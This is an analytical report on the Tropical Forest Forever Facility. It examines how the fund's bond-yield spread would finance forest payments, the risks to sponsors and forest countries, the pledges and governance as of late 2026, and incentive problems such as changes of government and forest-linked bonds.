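A government that pays landholders to keep their forest needs money for this every year. The facility would supply some of it from bond income, so the investment fund would have to borrow at about 5% and earn nearly 8% for decades.

### A dollar's path through the fund

Suppose a sponsor government lends the fund $1, private investors lend it another $4, and the fund buys $5 of bonds. In Brazil's February 2025 model the bonds yield 7.6%, so they pay 38 cents a year. The private investors receive 4.9% on their $4, or 19.6 cents, and the sponsor receives 4.9 cents. The remaining 13.5 cents goes to forest countries.

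Without the borrowed $4, the sponsor's dollar would produce only 2.7 cents for forests. Borrowing multiplies both the forest money and the sponsor's losses by five. If the bonds lose a tenth of their value, the sponsor's $1 shrinks to 50 cents, because the fund still owes the private investors $4.

With the full $125 billion, the fund would collect $9.5 billion a year in interest. Private lenders would get $4.9 billion and sponsors about $1.2 billion, leaving the forecast $3.4 billion for forest countries. That would pay for about 840 million hectares at $4 each, counted after deductions. Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website, gives a similar estimate of 800 to 900 million hectares that the fund can protect.

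Private investors would accept 4.9% only if they considered the loan extremely safe, so the fund hopes for the highest credit rating, AAA. Sponsors would accept roughly what the United States government pays on its long-term bonds, though TFFF's *Un mécanisme de financement innovant pour inciter à la conservation forestière* (2025), the French overview of the third concept note, left the sponsors' exact terms open.

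The 7.6% comes from a JP Morgan index of bonds issued by the governments of emerging economies, as Hoel-Holt and Valseth (2025) explain in *New financing mechanism for rainforest conservation*, a Vista Analyse study for Regnskogfondet. They give the index's credit rating as BB+, one step below investment grade. But by August 2025 TFFF was describing a portfolio of long-term, well-rated bonds from companies as well as governments, inside and outside the tropical forest countries.

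Well-rated bonds usually pay less. If the portfolio yielded 6.5% and the fund's own borrowing still cost 4.9%, the spread would be 1.6 percentage points and forest countries would get $2 billion a year instead of $3.4 billion. The fund could buy riskier bonds to earn more, but then it might struggle to get the AAA rating that makes its borrowing cheap.

Investors were still asking what the portfolio would contain when more than 50 representatives of banks, pension funds and asset managers met in Rotterdam in May 2026. According to the public notes of that meeting, Finance for Biodiversity Foundation's *Inside the TFFF* (2026), the interest rates and maturities of the fund's own bonds would also depend on its credit rating and market conditions. So the 7.6% and 4.9% are best read as illustrative.

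### Who is paid first

The fund would first cover its operating costs, then pay private lenders, sponsors and forest countries, in that order. It would also put money into reserves before passing any to the facility.

Because forest countries are paid last, a modest fall in the fund's income would cut their payments sharply. Suppose some borrowers stop paying interest and income drops by 10%, from $9.5 billion to $8.55 billion. Lenders and sponsors would still receive their full payments, while the forest money would fall by 28%, to about $2.4 billion. If income dropped by 36%, forest countries would get nothing. It would have to drop by 48% before private lenders lost any interest.

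Hoel-Holt and Valseth make a similar comparison and conclude that the design moves risk mainly onto forest countries. Sponsors would lose less from a small drop in income than if everyone shared the loss in proportion, although many critics say the design transfers risk from private investors to sponsors. Forest countries put up no capital, so they risk income, but they could still lose money in practice if they had hired forest guards expecting that income.

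The comparison counts missed interest but not lost principal. If defaults permanently destroyed 5% of the portfolio, the fund would lose $6.25 billion, nearly two years of forest payments. It could then stop paying forest countries until it had rebuilt its capital, or keep paying them and let the sponsors' cushion shrink.

The fund would also monitor the ratio of its debt to its assets, and TFFF says the fund could cut transfers to the facility if a fall in markets pushed that ratio too high. A fall in bond prices could therefore stop payments to forest countries even in a year when every borrower paid its interest in full.

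Sponsors would begin to get their capital back after ten years. If the fund sold some of its bonds to repay the whole $25 billion, it would be left with $100 billion of bonds, $100 billion of debt and no capital to absorb losses, and it would probably lose its AAA rating. It therefore has to save the money out of profits. If it kept a fifth of the forecast surplus and reinvested it at 7.6%, it would need about 18 years to save $25 billion, assuming no defaults. Forest countries would receive about $2.7 billion a year in the meantime.

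The TFFF expects the fund to earn enough for both the forest payments and the repayments. It's hard to see how it could on the February 2025 figures, since even the whole surplus would cover payments at $4 a hectare only after deductions had reduced them. Unless deductions are large or the fund lengthens the repayment period, the rate has to fall or the spread has to exceed 2.7%.

### How much depends on the spread

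A spread of 3 percentage points on $125 billion would produce $3.75 billion a year, or $3.75 a hectare on a billion hectares. Each percentage point lost would reduce the annual total by $1.25 billion. The table gives the payment per hectare, before deductions, for three sizes of fund. The middle column assumes that sponsors provide $10 billion and private investors lend $40 billion. *A Blended Finance Blueprint for Tropical Forest Protection and Restoration*, from the Dutch development bank FMO, says $10 billion of sponsor capital could attract that $40 billion.

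| Spread | $125 billion fund | $50 billion fund | $10 billion fund with no borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.75 | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| 2.7% | $3.38 | $1.35 | $0.27 |
| 2% | $2.50 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| 1% | $1.25 | $0.50 | $0.10 |

If managers and administrators together took 0.2% of the assets each year, a full-sized fund would spend $250 million a year on them, or about 7% of the forest payments. Hoel-Holt and Valseth did not assess these costs, and the investors in Rotterdam stressed the need to keep them low.

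The spread narrows if yields on emerging-market bonds fall or the fund's own borrowing costs rise. Those yields fall when investors become more confident in the countries, and the fund's borrowing costs rise when interest rates rise in rich countries. Bonds the fund already owns keep paying their fixed rate, so the danger comes when old bonds mature and the fund has to reinvest or borrow again. If it borrowed for ten years at 4.9% to buy twenty-year bonds at 7.6%, it would have to borrow again halfway through. If the new rate were 6.5%, the spread on that money would fall from 2.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

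Rules about what the fund may buy could also affect the spread. More than 70% of the investors who answered a survey before the Rotterdam meeting wanted the fund to avoid investments that carry a risk of deforestation. But they ranked a strong balance of risk and return as what would most encourage them to invest. TFFF was still discussing the detailed list of exclusions with credit rating agencies in August 2025.

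### Whether the profit is really a subsidy

Borrowers promise to pay the 7.6%, but the fund will earn less if some of them default. If 3% of the portfolio defaulted each year and the fund recovered half of that money, it would lose 1.5% a year. The spread would shrink from 2.7% to 1.2%, and forest countries would get $1.5 billion instead of the forecast $3.4 billion. Hoel-Holt and Valseth note that the forecast makes no allowance for such losses.

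The main economic objection to the fund is that there is no "free lunch" in international capital markets, as Harstad wrote in The Korea Times. In his example, the fund pays investors 5% and earns 8%. Investors demand 8% from some borrowers because those borrowers may not repay, so anyone who collects the higher rate has to bear that risk.

The objection rests on simple accounting. The fund spends $125 billion on bonds worth $125 billion. If private lenders hold a safe claim worth $100 billion, the rest of the fund's future payouts are worth $25 billion, split between sponsors and forest countries. Any value that goes to forest countries therefore leaves the sponsors with a share worth less than the $25 billion they put in. That shortfall is a gift to forest countries, even though the sponsors' budgets may record it as a loan.

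Hoel-Holt and Valseth estimated how much sponsors would in effect give away by accepting a 4.9% return. They placed the sponsors' risk between that of a AAA bond and that of a BB+ bond, and assumed that a market investor would want 5.8% to 6.8% for taking it. On $25 billion, the difference would be between $225 million and $475 million a year.

Norway's budget separates ordinary spending, which competes with schools and hospitals for money, from loans, which don't. If a loan's return is too low for its risk, Norway normally counts part of the loan as ordinary spending. The finance ministry's standard share is 35%, while Norfund, the state's development investor, has used 25%. Hoel-Holt and Valseth recommended 20% to 25% for the forest fund. If every sponsor used that range, together they would record between $5 billion and $6.25 billion of the $25 billion as spending.

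That weakens the claim that the scheme doesn't compete with aid. A government that followed the recommendation would have to take a fifth or a quarter of its pledge from the same budget that pays for aid. For Norway, which pledged up to $3 billion, that would be up to $600 million or $750 million.

The estimate is rough because the range of 5.8% to 6.8% is a band around the midpoint between two bond yields. A donor who gave away the $6.25 billion directly could fund less than two years of the forecast forest payments, yet the fund is supposed to make them for decades. If market prices are right, the forest countries' income must be far less certain than the forecast suggests. The fund can do as well as its supporters hope only if investors demand more interest from emerging economies than the risk of default justifies.

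### What supporters say in reply

TFFF's own simulations imply that sponsors face very little risk. According to figures it shared with Hoel-Holt and Valseth, sponsors have only a 4.46% chance of earning less than 4.9% over the life of their investment. Even in those cases they would receive, on average, 97% of what they were due. Using TFFF's view of the risk, Hoel-Holt and Valseth calculated that Norway would need to count only 9% of its contribution as spending, but they did not check the simulations in detail.

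Forest countries have much less protection. The Brazilian government's models give a 60% chance that their payments would have to fall slightly at some point. João Paulo de Resende, an undersecretary at Brazil's finance ministry, considers the risk minimal over the long run because most fluctuations in the fund's value should be small.

Any such simulation is difficult because defaults tend to happen together. If 50 borrowing countries each had an independent 2% chance of defaulting in a year, about one would default in a typical year, and the fund could absorb the loss. But a world recession or a jump in American interest rates could push ten into trouble at once. Such crises have been rare, so a model's estimate of their frequency depends heavily on its assumptions.

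A better argument for the fund is that it could wait for bond prices to recover after a fall. An ordinary bond fund may have to sell during a panic because its customers want their money back, while a fund with ten or twenty years before it has to repay anyone can keep collecting interest. Investors who can't wait will pay less for risky bonds, so a fund that can wait may earn more than just compensation for the risk of default. This advantage depends on how long the fund's own debt lasts, and the fund has not yet issued any.

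Matthey argues in *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* that if borrowing cheaply to invest in emerging-market bonds worked, governments would already be doing it. Germany could borrow at or below zero interest for years after the financial crisis. It could have bought these bonds and used the profit to fund its budget, but neither Germany nor any other government did.

This is suggestive, but Germany had other reasons to hold back. A finance minister who borrowed billions to speculate on foreign bonds would have had a hard time in parliament, even if the expected profit was real. The World Bank has also done something related for decades, borrowing cheaply with the backing of government capital and lending to poorer countries. But it charges those countries much less than the market would, and they try hard not to default on it. The forest fund would be one bondholder among many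 and could not expect countries to try as hard to repay it.

Supporters could also accept that the scheme contains a subsidy and defend it. Taxpayers in rich countries benefit from tropical forests, so it's reasonable for them to pay. A loan that costs them a quarter of its face value may be the only way their governments will agree to pay. The remaining complaint would be that the cost is hidden, which sponsors could fix by adopting Norway's budgeting method.

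Some investors think the fund can raise the private money. One at the asset manager Ninety One told Sustainable Investor that borrowing $100 billion was achievable over time. The forest scientist Robert Nasi praised the idea of long-term funding but called the fund's dependence on capital markets its biggest weakness, according to IPE, a magazine for pension funds.

### How the fund would have fared in past crises

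The Center for Global Development tested an earlier version of the design against the 2008 financial crisis. If the fund had started in 2007, it would have lost about 25% of its value by 2009. It could still have serviced its debt, and it would have recovered fully by 2012 and earned a 30% return for forest countries by 2015.

The same fall would be more dangerous for the fund as Brazil now plans it. Sponsor capital would make up only 20% of the money, so a 25% loss would leave $93.75 billion of bonds against $100 billion of debt. According to Matthey, JP Morgan's index has fallen by a similar amount several times. The table applies his figures to a $125 billion fund that holds the whole index and has no reserves.

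| Crisis | Fall in the index | Value of the fund | Compared with $100 billion of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's default, 2001 | 18% | $102.5 billion | $2.5 billion above |
| Brazil's election, 2002 | 23% | $96.3 billion | $3.8 billion below |
| Global financial crisis, 2008 | 29% | $88.8 billion | $11.3 billion below |

The fund might not put all its money into emerging markets. If 80% of the fund fell as far as the index did in 2008 and the rest held its value, the fund would be worth $96 billion, which is still less than its debt.

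These are falls in market price, and most of the bonds in the index kept paying interest. A fund in that position could keep paying its lenders and wait for prices to recover, as the earlier version would have done. But credit rating agencies might downgrade a fund that owed more than it owned, and it would have to pay higher interest to refinance any debt that came due before the recovery. It would almost certainly suspend payments to forest countries to protect its ratio of debt to assets.

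The recovery after 2009 was also unusually quick. Central banks cut interest rates almost to zero, which raised the price of existing bonds and made new borrowing cheap. A crisis in which interest rates rose would be a harder test for the fund. The Brazilian government estimates that the fund would have come under financial stress twice in the past 20 years, in 2008 and during the Covid pandemic. Central banks cut rates sharply both times.

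A global crisis would cut forest countries' income from the fund in the same year that it cut their tax revenue and raised their borrowing costs. If the investors in Rotterdam get what they want, development banks may guarantee part of the fund's debt. The guarantee would protect lenders and help the fund's credit rating, but it would help forest countries only indirectly unless it also covered their payments.

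### Paying for forests with poor countries' interest

The fund would earn its profit largely from interest developing countries pay. Campaign groups argue that these countries would therefore be paying for their own forest protection, and that private investors, sponsors and administrators would take a share first.

A simple calculation gives this some support. Suppose a forest country has sold $1 billion of bonds at 7.6% interest, and the fund owns them all. The country pays the fund $76 million a year in interest. The fund passes $49 million to its lenders and sponsors and $27 million to the facility, which divides it among all the forest countries in the scheme. A heavily indebted country with little forest could easily pay more in interest than it got back.

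But the country would owe the $76 million no matter who owned its bonds. If the fund buys them from an American pension fund, the country pays no more than before, and $27 million that used to go to the pension fund now goes to forests. One of TFFF's stated aims is to become a major new investor in the debt of developing economies. Extra demand for their bonds should slightly lower their borrowing rates.

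The stronger version of the criticism is that the scheme works best when investors distrust developing countries and charge them high rates. If debt relief or better economic policies brought those rates down from 7.6% to 6%, the fund's spread on new bonds would fall from 2.7% to 1.1%, but the countries would save far more in interest than they lost in forest payments. A forest scheme funded by a tax on rich countries' emissions wouldn't have this problem, but their parliaments would have to approve it.

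The fund would also move money between poor countries in ways nobody chose. A government with no rainforest may pay 9% on its debt because it is close to default, and part of that interest would go to Brazil, which is richer. Sustainable Investor compares the fund with a debt-for-nature swap, in which a country replaces expensive debt with cheaper debt and spends what it saves on conservation. The fund would instead leave each country's debt as it was and give the profit to whichever countries had the most forest.

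### What sponsors have promised

Sponsors had pledged about $6.7 billion by November 2025, and the total was unchanged when investors met in Rotterdam in May 2026. Pledges reached $7.8 billion by 11 November 2026, during COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. A group of philanthropies added $88 million that day, according to Exame's *Filantropia promete US$ 88 milhões ao fundo brasileiro de florestas na COP31* (2026).

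Canada joined four days later. It pledged up to 560 million Canadian dollars over four years, according to UA.News' *Canada pledges up to $392.5 million to tropical forest fund*, which relays a report by Asharq Al-Awsat. The pledge brought the total to about $8.3 billion, according to Exame (2026).

| Sponsor | Pledge | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Up to $3 billion | Depends on the fund reaching $10 billion by the end of 2026 |
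| Brazil | $1 billion | |
| Indonesia | $1 billion | |
| United Kingdom | £400 million (a little over $500 million) | |
| Netherlands | Up to $500 million | Over ten years, still conditional |
| Canada | Up to $392.5 million | Over four years, form not stated |
| Philanthropies | $88 million | Still a promise |
| Germany, France, Luxembourg and Portugal | About $1.8 billion together | |

The last row is the total minus the other pledges. The figures for Brazil, Indonesia and the United Kingdom come from UA.News' *Indonesia and Brazil pledge $1bn each to TFFF*, which relays a report by The Independent.

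The fund's managers want at least $10 billion from sponsors by the end of 2026, down from the original target of $25 billion. Fernando Haddad, then Brazil's finance minister, had suggested the lower figure just before the launch, when he told Bloomberg that the fund could raise that much within a year, Carbon Brief reported. Based on the published total, the fund was $1.7 billion short six weeks before the deadline.

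### Why the total overstates what is secure

Norway will not pay any of its $3 billion until the fund reaches $10 billion, but the published total counts Norway's own pledge towards that threshold. Without Norway, the pledges come to about $5.3 billion.

Reports also differ on how much Norway would pay. Exame gives the full $3 billion, while UA.News reports that Norway is ready to provide up to 20% of the initial $10 billion target, or $2 billion. If the 20% limit applied to the total the fund eventually raised, Norway would owe the full $3 billion only once that total reached $15 billion.

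Under either reading of the limit, Norway would pay $2 billion into a fund of exactly $10 billion, and the other sponsors would need to supply $8 billion. They have promised $5.3 billion, so the gap would be $2.7 billion instead of $1.7 billion. If Norway agreed to count its full pledge towards the threshold but limited its contribution to 20% of the money actually paid in, the others would need to promise $7 billion. Norway would then add $1.75 billion, and the fund would start with $8.75 billion.

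Norway could relax its terms if the total came close. It has put more money and effort into the scheme than any other rich country, so it would probably be reluctant to let the fund collapse over a few hundred million dollars. But the condition is meant to push other governments into paying, and it is less likely to do so if they expect Norway to waive it.

Other pledges are uncertain too. The Dutch contribution is conditional, and the government has sent its terms to parliament. Canada hasn't said whether its money would come as capital, a loan or a guarantee. A guarantee could help the fund borrow but would not give it cash to invest. Without the Norwegian and Dutch money, the pledges total about $4.8 billion. Nobody can pay in until the fund legally exists and has a bank account, which Exame expects by the end of December.

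Many of the sponsors' payments would also arrive slowly. If the Netherlands spread its $500 million evenly over ten years, the fund would have only $50 million of it after the first year. If sponsors promised $10 billion in all and paid a tenth each year, the fund would have $1 billion after the first payment. It could then borrow perhaps $4 billion more and, at the official spread, would earn about $135 million a year for forests.

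### The targets and the first payments

Announcements differ on the fund's target size, almost certainly because some use Canadian dollars and others US dollars. Exame, citing the Canadian government, reports a target of $35 billion from sponsors and up to $140 billion from private investors, while Brazil and the Netherlands put these figures at $25 billion and $100 billion. At the exchange rate implied by Canada's pledge, 35 billion Canadian dollars is about 24.5 billion US dollars, and 140 billion is about 98 billion.

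The reported starting dates are hard to reconcile. Human Rights Watch reports that the fund plans to invest its first sponsor capital and make its first payments to forest countries in 2027. But the Dutch government expects the design work to finish only in mid-2027, after which the facility can definitively start.

Both could be true if the fund moved very quickly. If it had $10 billion from sponsors and invested all of it at the start of July 2027, by the end of the year it would have earned about $135 million above its cost of capital, or 13.5 cents a hectare on a billion hectares. A payment based on a full year's income would have to wait until the second half of 2028. The fund would probably still be small then, since it would first need a credit rating and buyers for its bonds.

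## Who governs the facility and what holds a country to its side

A board of governments will decide which countries receive the first payments. The board has seven members so far: Brazil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Indonesia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. On 22 July 2026 they adopted the facility's founding document, the Charter, and confirmed Brazil and Norway as co-chairs for the initial phase, according to TFFF.

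The Charter commits the board to equal representation of forest countries and sponsors. The board can have up to 12 members now and up to 18 once the facility is operating, which would mean nine from each side. If it decides by simple majority, neither side could tighten or loosen the payment rules without at least one vote from the other.

The two sides overlap, though. Brazil and Indonesia have each pledged $1 billion, so they would be sponsors as well as recipients. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is the only current member that would be only a recipient, but it clears too much forest to qualify. As many as 74 forest countries would share nine seats, leaving up to 65 without one.

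A technical and scientific panel and a council of Indigenous peoples and local communities will advise the board. The chairs of both can attend board meetings but have no say in its decisions. Fern wants these communities to have a larger role.

### The World Bank's limited role

As trustee, the World Bank will send money to forest countries on the board's instructions, according to COP30's *The World Bank Confirmed as Trustee and Interim Host*. It will also temporarily host the facility's secretariat. The concept note proposed hosting it there for three years, after which the board would decide whether to continue the arrangement, according to a news story reposted in Little Bunker's *Brazil hails World Bank decision to host forest fund ahead of COP30* (2025).

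The World Bank will not help govern the investment fund, raise its capital or choose its investments, although it may provide some treasury services, according to its *AIC Decision on appeal #101* (2026). The decision was about whether the public could read the paper that the bank's directors discussed before approving the facility. The bank had hired an outside expert to assess the proposal and had promised to keep the assessment confidential. The bank's committee upheld the refusal to publish any of the paper, so outsiders can't check what the expert concluded.

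The investment fund will have its own statutes and board, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the TFFF (Tropical Forest Forever Facility)*. Luxembourg will host the fund. Plans-for-the-Planet expected it to open in October 2026, but it had not opened by mid-November. Luxembourg will charge the fund an annual tax of 0.01% of its net assets, or $12.5 million at full size, and has promised to reinvest this money in the scheme from 2030.

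This separation limits what parity on the facility's board can achieve. The board can change how the facility divides its money among forest countries, but the investment fund's policies determine how much there is to divide.

The Charter also leaves most of the practical rules to the operations manual. When the facility launched, WRI said the manual would have to address degradation and leakage and prioritize intact rainforest, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP30 launches global forest finance facility amid indigenous rights concerns* (2025). The manual will also have to settle the canopy threshold and the deduction at 0.3%. The board can move to the operational phase when it considers the facility mature enough. TFFF's examples of what that requires are an adopted manual and a legally established investment fund.

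### What a country accepts by joining

Besides keeping clearing low and monitoring its forest, a country must manage its finances transparently under the draft rules, according to Carbon Brief's *Could Brazil's Tropical Forest Forever fund help tackle climate change*. Some countries would need help to meet this condition, and Aquino told the foundation network F20 (2025) that a special platform would offer technical assistance. Investors at the Rotterdam meeting were still asking what countries would have to disclose before and after each payment, according to the Finance for Biodiversity Foundation.

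A country must also use the payments to add to its forest budget, not replace it, according to WWF's *Sustainable Finance for Forest Conservation*. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year of its own money on forests and then receives $160 million from the facility. If it spends all of the payment on forests, the total should rise to $260 million. If the finance ministry cuts the government's own spending to $40 million, the total rises only to $200 million, and $60 million of the payment has in effect gone to something else.

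It would be hard to prove that the government had broken the rule. The ministry could claim that a recession would have forced the same cut, and the facility would have to estimate what the budget would have been without the payments. The facility could instead require spending to stay at its average for recent years. That would be easier to check, but it would penalize governments that had already been generous.

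The most specific condition is that at least 20% of the payments must go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for this share, says it was a response to demands from communities and civil society.

### The argument over the 20%

The main objection is that the money would still pass through national governments, some of which are in conflict with the communities they are supposed to pay. Fern wants as much of the money as possible to go directly to communities, because they hold or manage more than half of the world's intact forests.

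The communities' share also looks small for the area they look after. Suppose communities hold half the forest in a country that has 50 million hectares of it and receives $180 million. They would get $36 million, or $1.44 for each hectare they hold. If ranchers elsewhere then raised the country's clearing rate from 0.1% to 0.29%, the communities' share would fall to about $28 million, even if they had cleared no forest themselves.

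Supporters reply that communities helped design the arrangement through the Global Alliance of Territorial Communities, an international coalition of Indigenous and local groups. According to Rainforest Foundation US's *Building a Fairer Forest Finance System*, they did so to secure fair and direct access to the money. The Nature Conservancy's *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) Executive Summary* describes how an international agency could distribute money that does not go through a national government, under the guidance of the communities' advisory council. The facility also plans an independent body to hear complaints.

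This addresses the worry about governments better than the complaint about the amount. Mendham and colleagues would raise the share to between 30% and 40%, provided that communities keep looking after the forest, according to Plans-for-the-Planet. Some evidence suggests that communities would meet that condition. Brazil's Indigenous territories lost 1% of their native vegetation over three decades, compared with 20% on private land, according to a MapBiomas analysis cited in AP's *Indigenous, environmental groups warn far-right gains in Brazil’s Congress threaten protections*. Some of that gap may be due to remoteness.

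A larger share for communities would also weaken the government's incentive to prevent clearing. When a country loses $400 for a cleared hectare, a government that keeps 80% of the payments bears $320 of the loss. If it kept only 60%, it would bear $240. The rest would fall on communities, which can't end farm subsidies or send police to evict land grabbers.

### What a government loses by giving up

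The facility can reduce or stop a country's payments, but a country that resumes clearing does not have to return the money it has already received. Suppose the country above has received $180 million a year for ten years. A new government then opens the forest to ranchers, and clearing rises above the 0.5% ceiling. The country keeps the $1.8 billion and loses only future payments.

How much that matters to the government depends on how long it expects to be in office and whether it cares what happens afterwards. The table uses a 5% discount rate, with payments at the end of each year.

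| How far ahead the government looks | Value today of the payments it would lose |
|---|---|
| For ever | $3.6 billion |
| Ten years | $1.39 billion |
| Four years | $638 million |
| It leaves before the next payment | $0 |

If opening the forest were worth $1 billion to the government and its supporters, the government would expect a net loss if it looked ten years ahead but a net gain if it looked only four. A government that cared only about its own budget would have no financial reason to hold back in its last year, because the facility pays after the year's forest has been measured, so the smaller payment would go to its successor.

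The same timing weakens the reward for protecting forest. A government that acts against ranchers in its last year pays for the police and loses the ranchers' votes, but the next government receives the payment.

A repayment rule would help, but it might also keep countries out. A poor country whose forest burned in a drought could owe hundreds of millions of dollars, and few finance ministers would accept that risk. The board would also struggle to collect from a government that had stopped cooperating.

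Regular payments might create some political resistance to clearing. Communities that had received $36 million a year would have reason to campaign against losing it, as would forest agencies whose staff depended on the rest. Their opposition would make it harder for a new government to change course, even if its leaders did not care about the money. That resistance would take years to develop, though, and ranchers would be organized too.

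### Forests as hostages

Buyers also have a commitment problem. *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016) describes a seller who owns a forest and is tempted to cut it down, and a buyer who would gain more from keeping it than the seller would from cutting it. They should be able to agree on a price. But if the seller expects to be paid soon, it will keep the forest standing while it waits, so the buyer will see no need to pay yet. If the buyer never pays, the seller cuts the trees.

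Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. An owner could earn $100 by clearing a forest, and a foreign buyer would lose $500 if the owner did so. The price of permanent protection is $150, and the interest rate is 10%. Each year the buyer decides whether to pay, and if the buyer doesn't pay, the owner decides whether to clear.

The owner gives up $10 by waiting a year, which is the interest on the $100 it could have earned. It is willing to wait if it has at least a 20% chance of being paid next year, because a 20% chance of an extra $50 is worth $10 on average. The buyer saves about $14 in today's money by paying a year later, and finds the delay worthwhile if the chance of losing the forest in the meantime is below 3.75%.

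Neither side can be predictable, because if the buyer were sure to pay next year, the owner would certainly wait, and the buyer would then put off paying again. In the stable outcome, each year the buyer pays with a probability of 20% and the owner, if unpaid, clears the forest with a probability of 3.75%. The forest is eventually protected in about 87% of cases and cleared in about 13%, although a deal on the first day would have left both sides better off.

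Harstad's 2011 version of the paper also shows, more surprisingly, that a forest can be less likely to survive if it is more valuable to the buyer. Suppose the buyer would now lose $1,000 and the price has doubled to $300. The owner would gain $200 by waiting for a payment, so a 5% chance of one is enough to keep it waiting, and the buyer can delay for longer. The yearly chance of clearing while the owner is unpaid stays at 3.75%, but the forest now survives only about 58% of the time.

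In Harstad's model, the problem gets worse when there are several possible buyers. The facility's slow fundraising fits this, since a government that benefits from tropical forests can hope that others will pay to protect them. But governments also hold back because of tight budgets or doubts about the fund, so the slow fundraising is weak evidence for the model.

The facility would rent conservation year by year instead of buying it once. Harstad finds that renting is inefficient, but works better than a sale when clearing is very profitable and protecting the forest would be expensive for the buyer. That describes much of the tropics, where a foreign government can't send its own rangers.

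The model assumes that each side responds only to the current situation, so a promise alone doesn't bind either side. The facility is partly a way around this. Once sponsors have put in their capital, a formula determines the payments, and nobody asks each year whether the country would have kept its forest anyway. This secures the buyers' commitment much more than the seller's, because the forest country can still change its mind. It also doesn't help until the sponsors have paid in.

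### Bonds that cost more when forest is lost

In The Korea Times, Harstad proposes instead that governments sell bonds or take out loans whose interest rates depend on what happens to their forests. Uruguay sold such a bond in 2022, with forest conservation as one of its targets. It pays more interest if it misses the forest target and less if it exceeds it. Chile, Thailand and Slovenia have also issued bonds tied to sustainability targets.

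A later government inherits the bond and must pay the higher rate if it misses the target. The government that sells the bond also gets the loan immediately, so it doesn't have to wait for a reward that might come after it has left office.

A bond that charges more interest as forest clearing increases would bind a successor government more tightly than the facility does, even though a finance minister should dislike losing a $180 million forest payment as much as paying $180 million in extra interest. The forest payment depends on how the investment fund performs, while the bond's terms are fixed in a contract. A lender can also sue or refuse to lend again if the government does not pay. And the facility's payment can't fall below zero, whereas a bond could keep charging more as clearing increased.

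The penalty has to be large enough to matter. If a country owed $1 billion on such a bond and the interest rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point when it missed its target, it would pay an extra $2.5 million a year, which is negligible beside the profits of a soy boom. For the penalty to reach $180 million a year, the country would have to owe $72 billion with the same quarter-point increase, or $18 billion if the rate rose by a full point.

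Harstad accepts that the existing bonds could be better designed. He recommends longer terms and larger changes in the interest rate, which could vary in proportion to the outcome. A proportional penalty would avoid the sudden drop in payment that the facility may create at 0.3%.

The design also depends on the borrower's finances. A country with little debt would have little at stake, while a heavily indebted one might default. It might default only on the forest bond and keep paying its other lenders, so Harstad wants the bond to include the usual legal protections for government debt. A country that couldn't sell bonds at a reasonable price would need a loan from a donor government.

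Ordinary investors who owned these bonds would earn more when the forest was cut down, so Harstad would rather sell the bonds mainly to donor countries and institutional investors. But donors might find it embarrassing to collect extra interest from a poor country after a bad fire season. If the country expected them to waive that interest, the bond would give it much less reason to protect its forest.

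Someone also has to choose the target, and a borrower will prefer an easy one. Uruguay's government accepted a financial penalty linked to its forest in its bond, but the country is outside the tropics and doesn't face the pressures found on the edge of the Amazon. To judge whether the bond has made a difference, researchers would have to estimate how much forest Uruguay would have kept without it.

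Bonds do not fully solve the problem of a government's last year in office, either. If the interest rate rises only after the year's forest loss has been measured, an outgoing government can still leave its successor to pay the higher interest, although the bond makes that bill more certain.

The investment fund already plans to hold developing countries' debt, so it could also buy forest-linked bonds. But its income from them would fall if borrowers exceeded their targets, at the same time as the facility owed those countries larger payments for standing forest.

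### Brazil's 2026 election

Brazil recently came close to the kind of change of government that worries Harstad. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who launched the facility, won re-election on 25 October 2026 with 51.78% of the vote to Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.21%, a margin of 4.4 million votes. Bolsonaro has asked for the result to be annulled, but KSAT's *Environmentalists celebrate Lula's reelection in Brazil* (2026) reports early signs that Brazil's institutions will accept it. The court is due to certify the result on 18 December.

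Bolsonaro had promised policies in line with those of his father, Jair Bolsonaro, who was president from 2019 to 2022. Amazon deforestation had fallen sharply during Lula's first two terms, but it rose by 72% under the elder Bolsonaro, according to Axios' *Bolsonaro's defeat is a climate turning point* (2022). His government weakened the agencies that enforce environmental law. Deforestation fell again under Lula, and in October 2026 the government announced the lowest Amazon deforestation rate on record.

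A similar rise would probably cost Brazil its whole payment. Plant-for-the-Planet estimates that deductions already take almost two-thirds of what Brazil could earn, leaving it $568 million a year. If clearing and fire both rose by 72% across the eligible forest, deductions would exceed the full amount. Over a four-year term, Brazil would lose about $2.3 billion if the investment fund were full-sized, and about $900 million if it had only $50 billion.

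The threat of losing these payments probably wouldn't have stopped a government like Jair Bolsonaro's by itself, because the sum is small beside the federal budget and many of his supporters wanted to clear land. It might have persuaded some state governors or members of Congress, especially if their own regions received part of the money. The election can't show whether the threat would work, because the facility hadn't paid Brazil anything that a new government could lose.

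The political risk remains despite Lula's victory. Bolsonaro's party is now the largest in both houses of Congress, and Brazil's Climate Observatory, a coalition of environmental groups, estimates that seven in ten incoming lawmakers oppose the coalition's agenda. The new Congress will also have to legislate on mining in Indigenous territories, because a Supreme Court judge has ordered it to. Congress could therefore make the forest payments harder for Brazil to earn, even if the president wants them.

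The Netherlands announced its pledge the day after the election, according to UA.News' *Lula’s re-election raises hopes for zero deforestation*. In Harstad's model, a buyer who learns that the owner is likely to conserve has more reason to wait. The Dutch government may instead have preferred to invest when its partner looked reliable, or it may have chosen the date long before the election.

### What holds the sponsors

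Sponsors can also change their minds, most easily before they have paid. The British government was expected to announce £400 million in June 2026, but the prime minister resigned on the first day of the week set aside for climate events, and no announcement followed. According to press reports cited by Plans-for-the-Planet, the finance minister had blocked the pledge because of budget pressure. Britain had joined the list of contributors by October, when Report covered the Dutch announcement.

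Paying in instalments prolongs the risk that a sponsor won't deliver its full pledge. If a sponsor promises $500 million in equal instalments over ten years and a new government stops paying after three, the investment fund receives $150 million and loses $350 million. At the planned ratio of four dollars borrowed from private investors for each sponsor dollar, it also loses the chance to borrow $1.4 billion. A pledge at a climate summit does not oblige the sponsor to keep paying, though a contract could.

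Money already in the fund should be much safer. Sponsors would start to get their capital back only after ten years, by which time most of their governments would have faced at least two elections. A new government could not cut that contribution in its first budget the way it could cut an annual aid grant. A single investment by sponsors could support payments for as long as 40 years, according to the concept note cited in a news explainer reposted by Little Bunker (2025).

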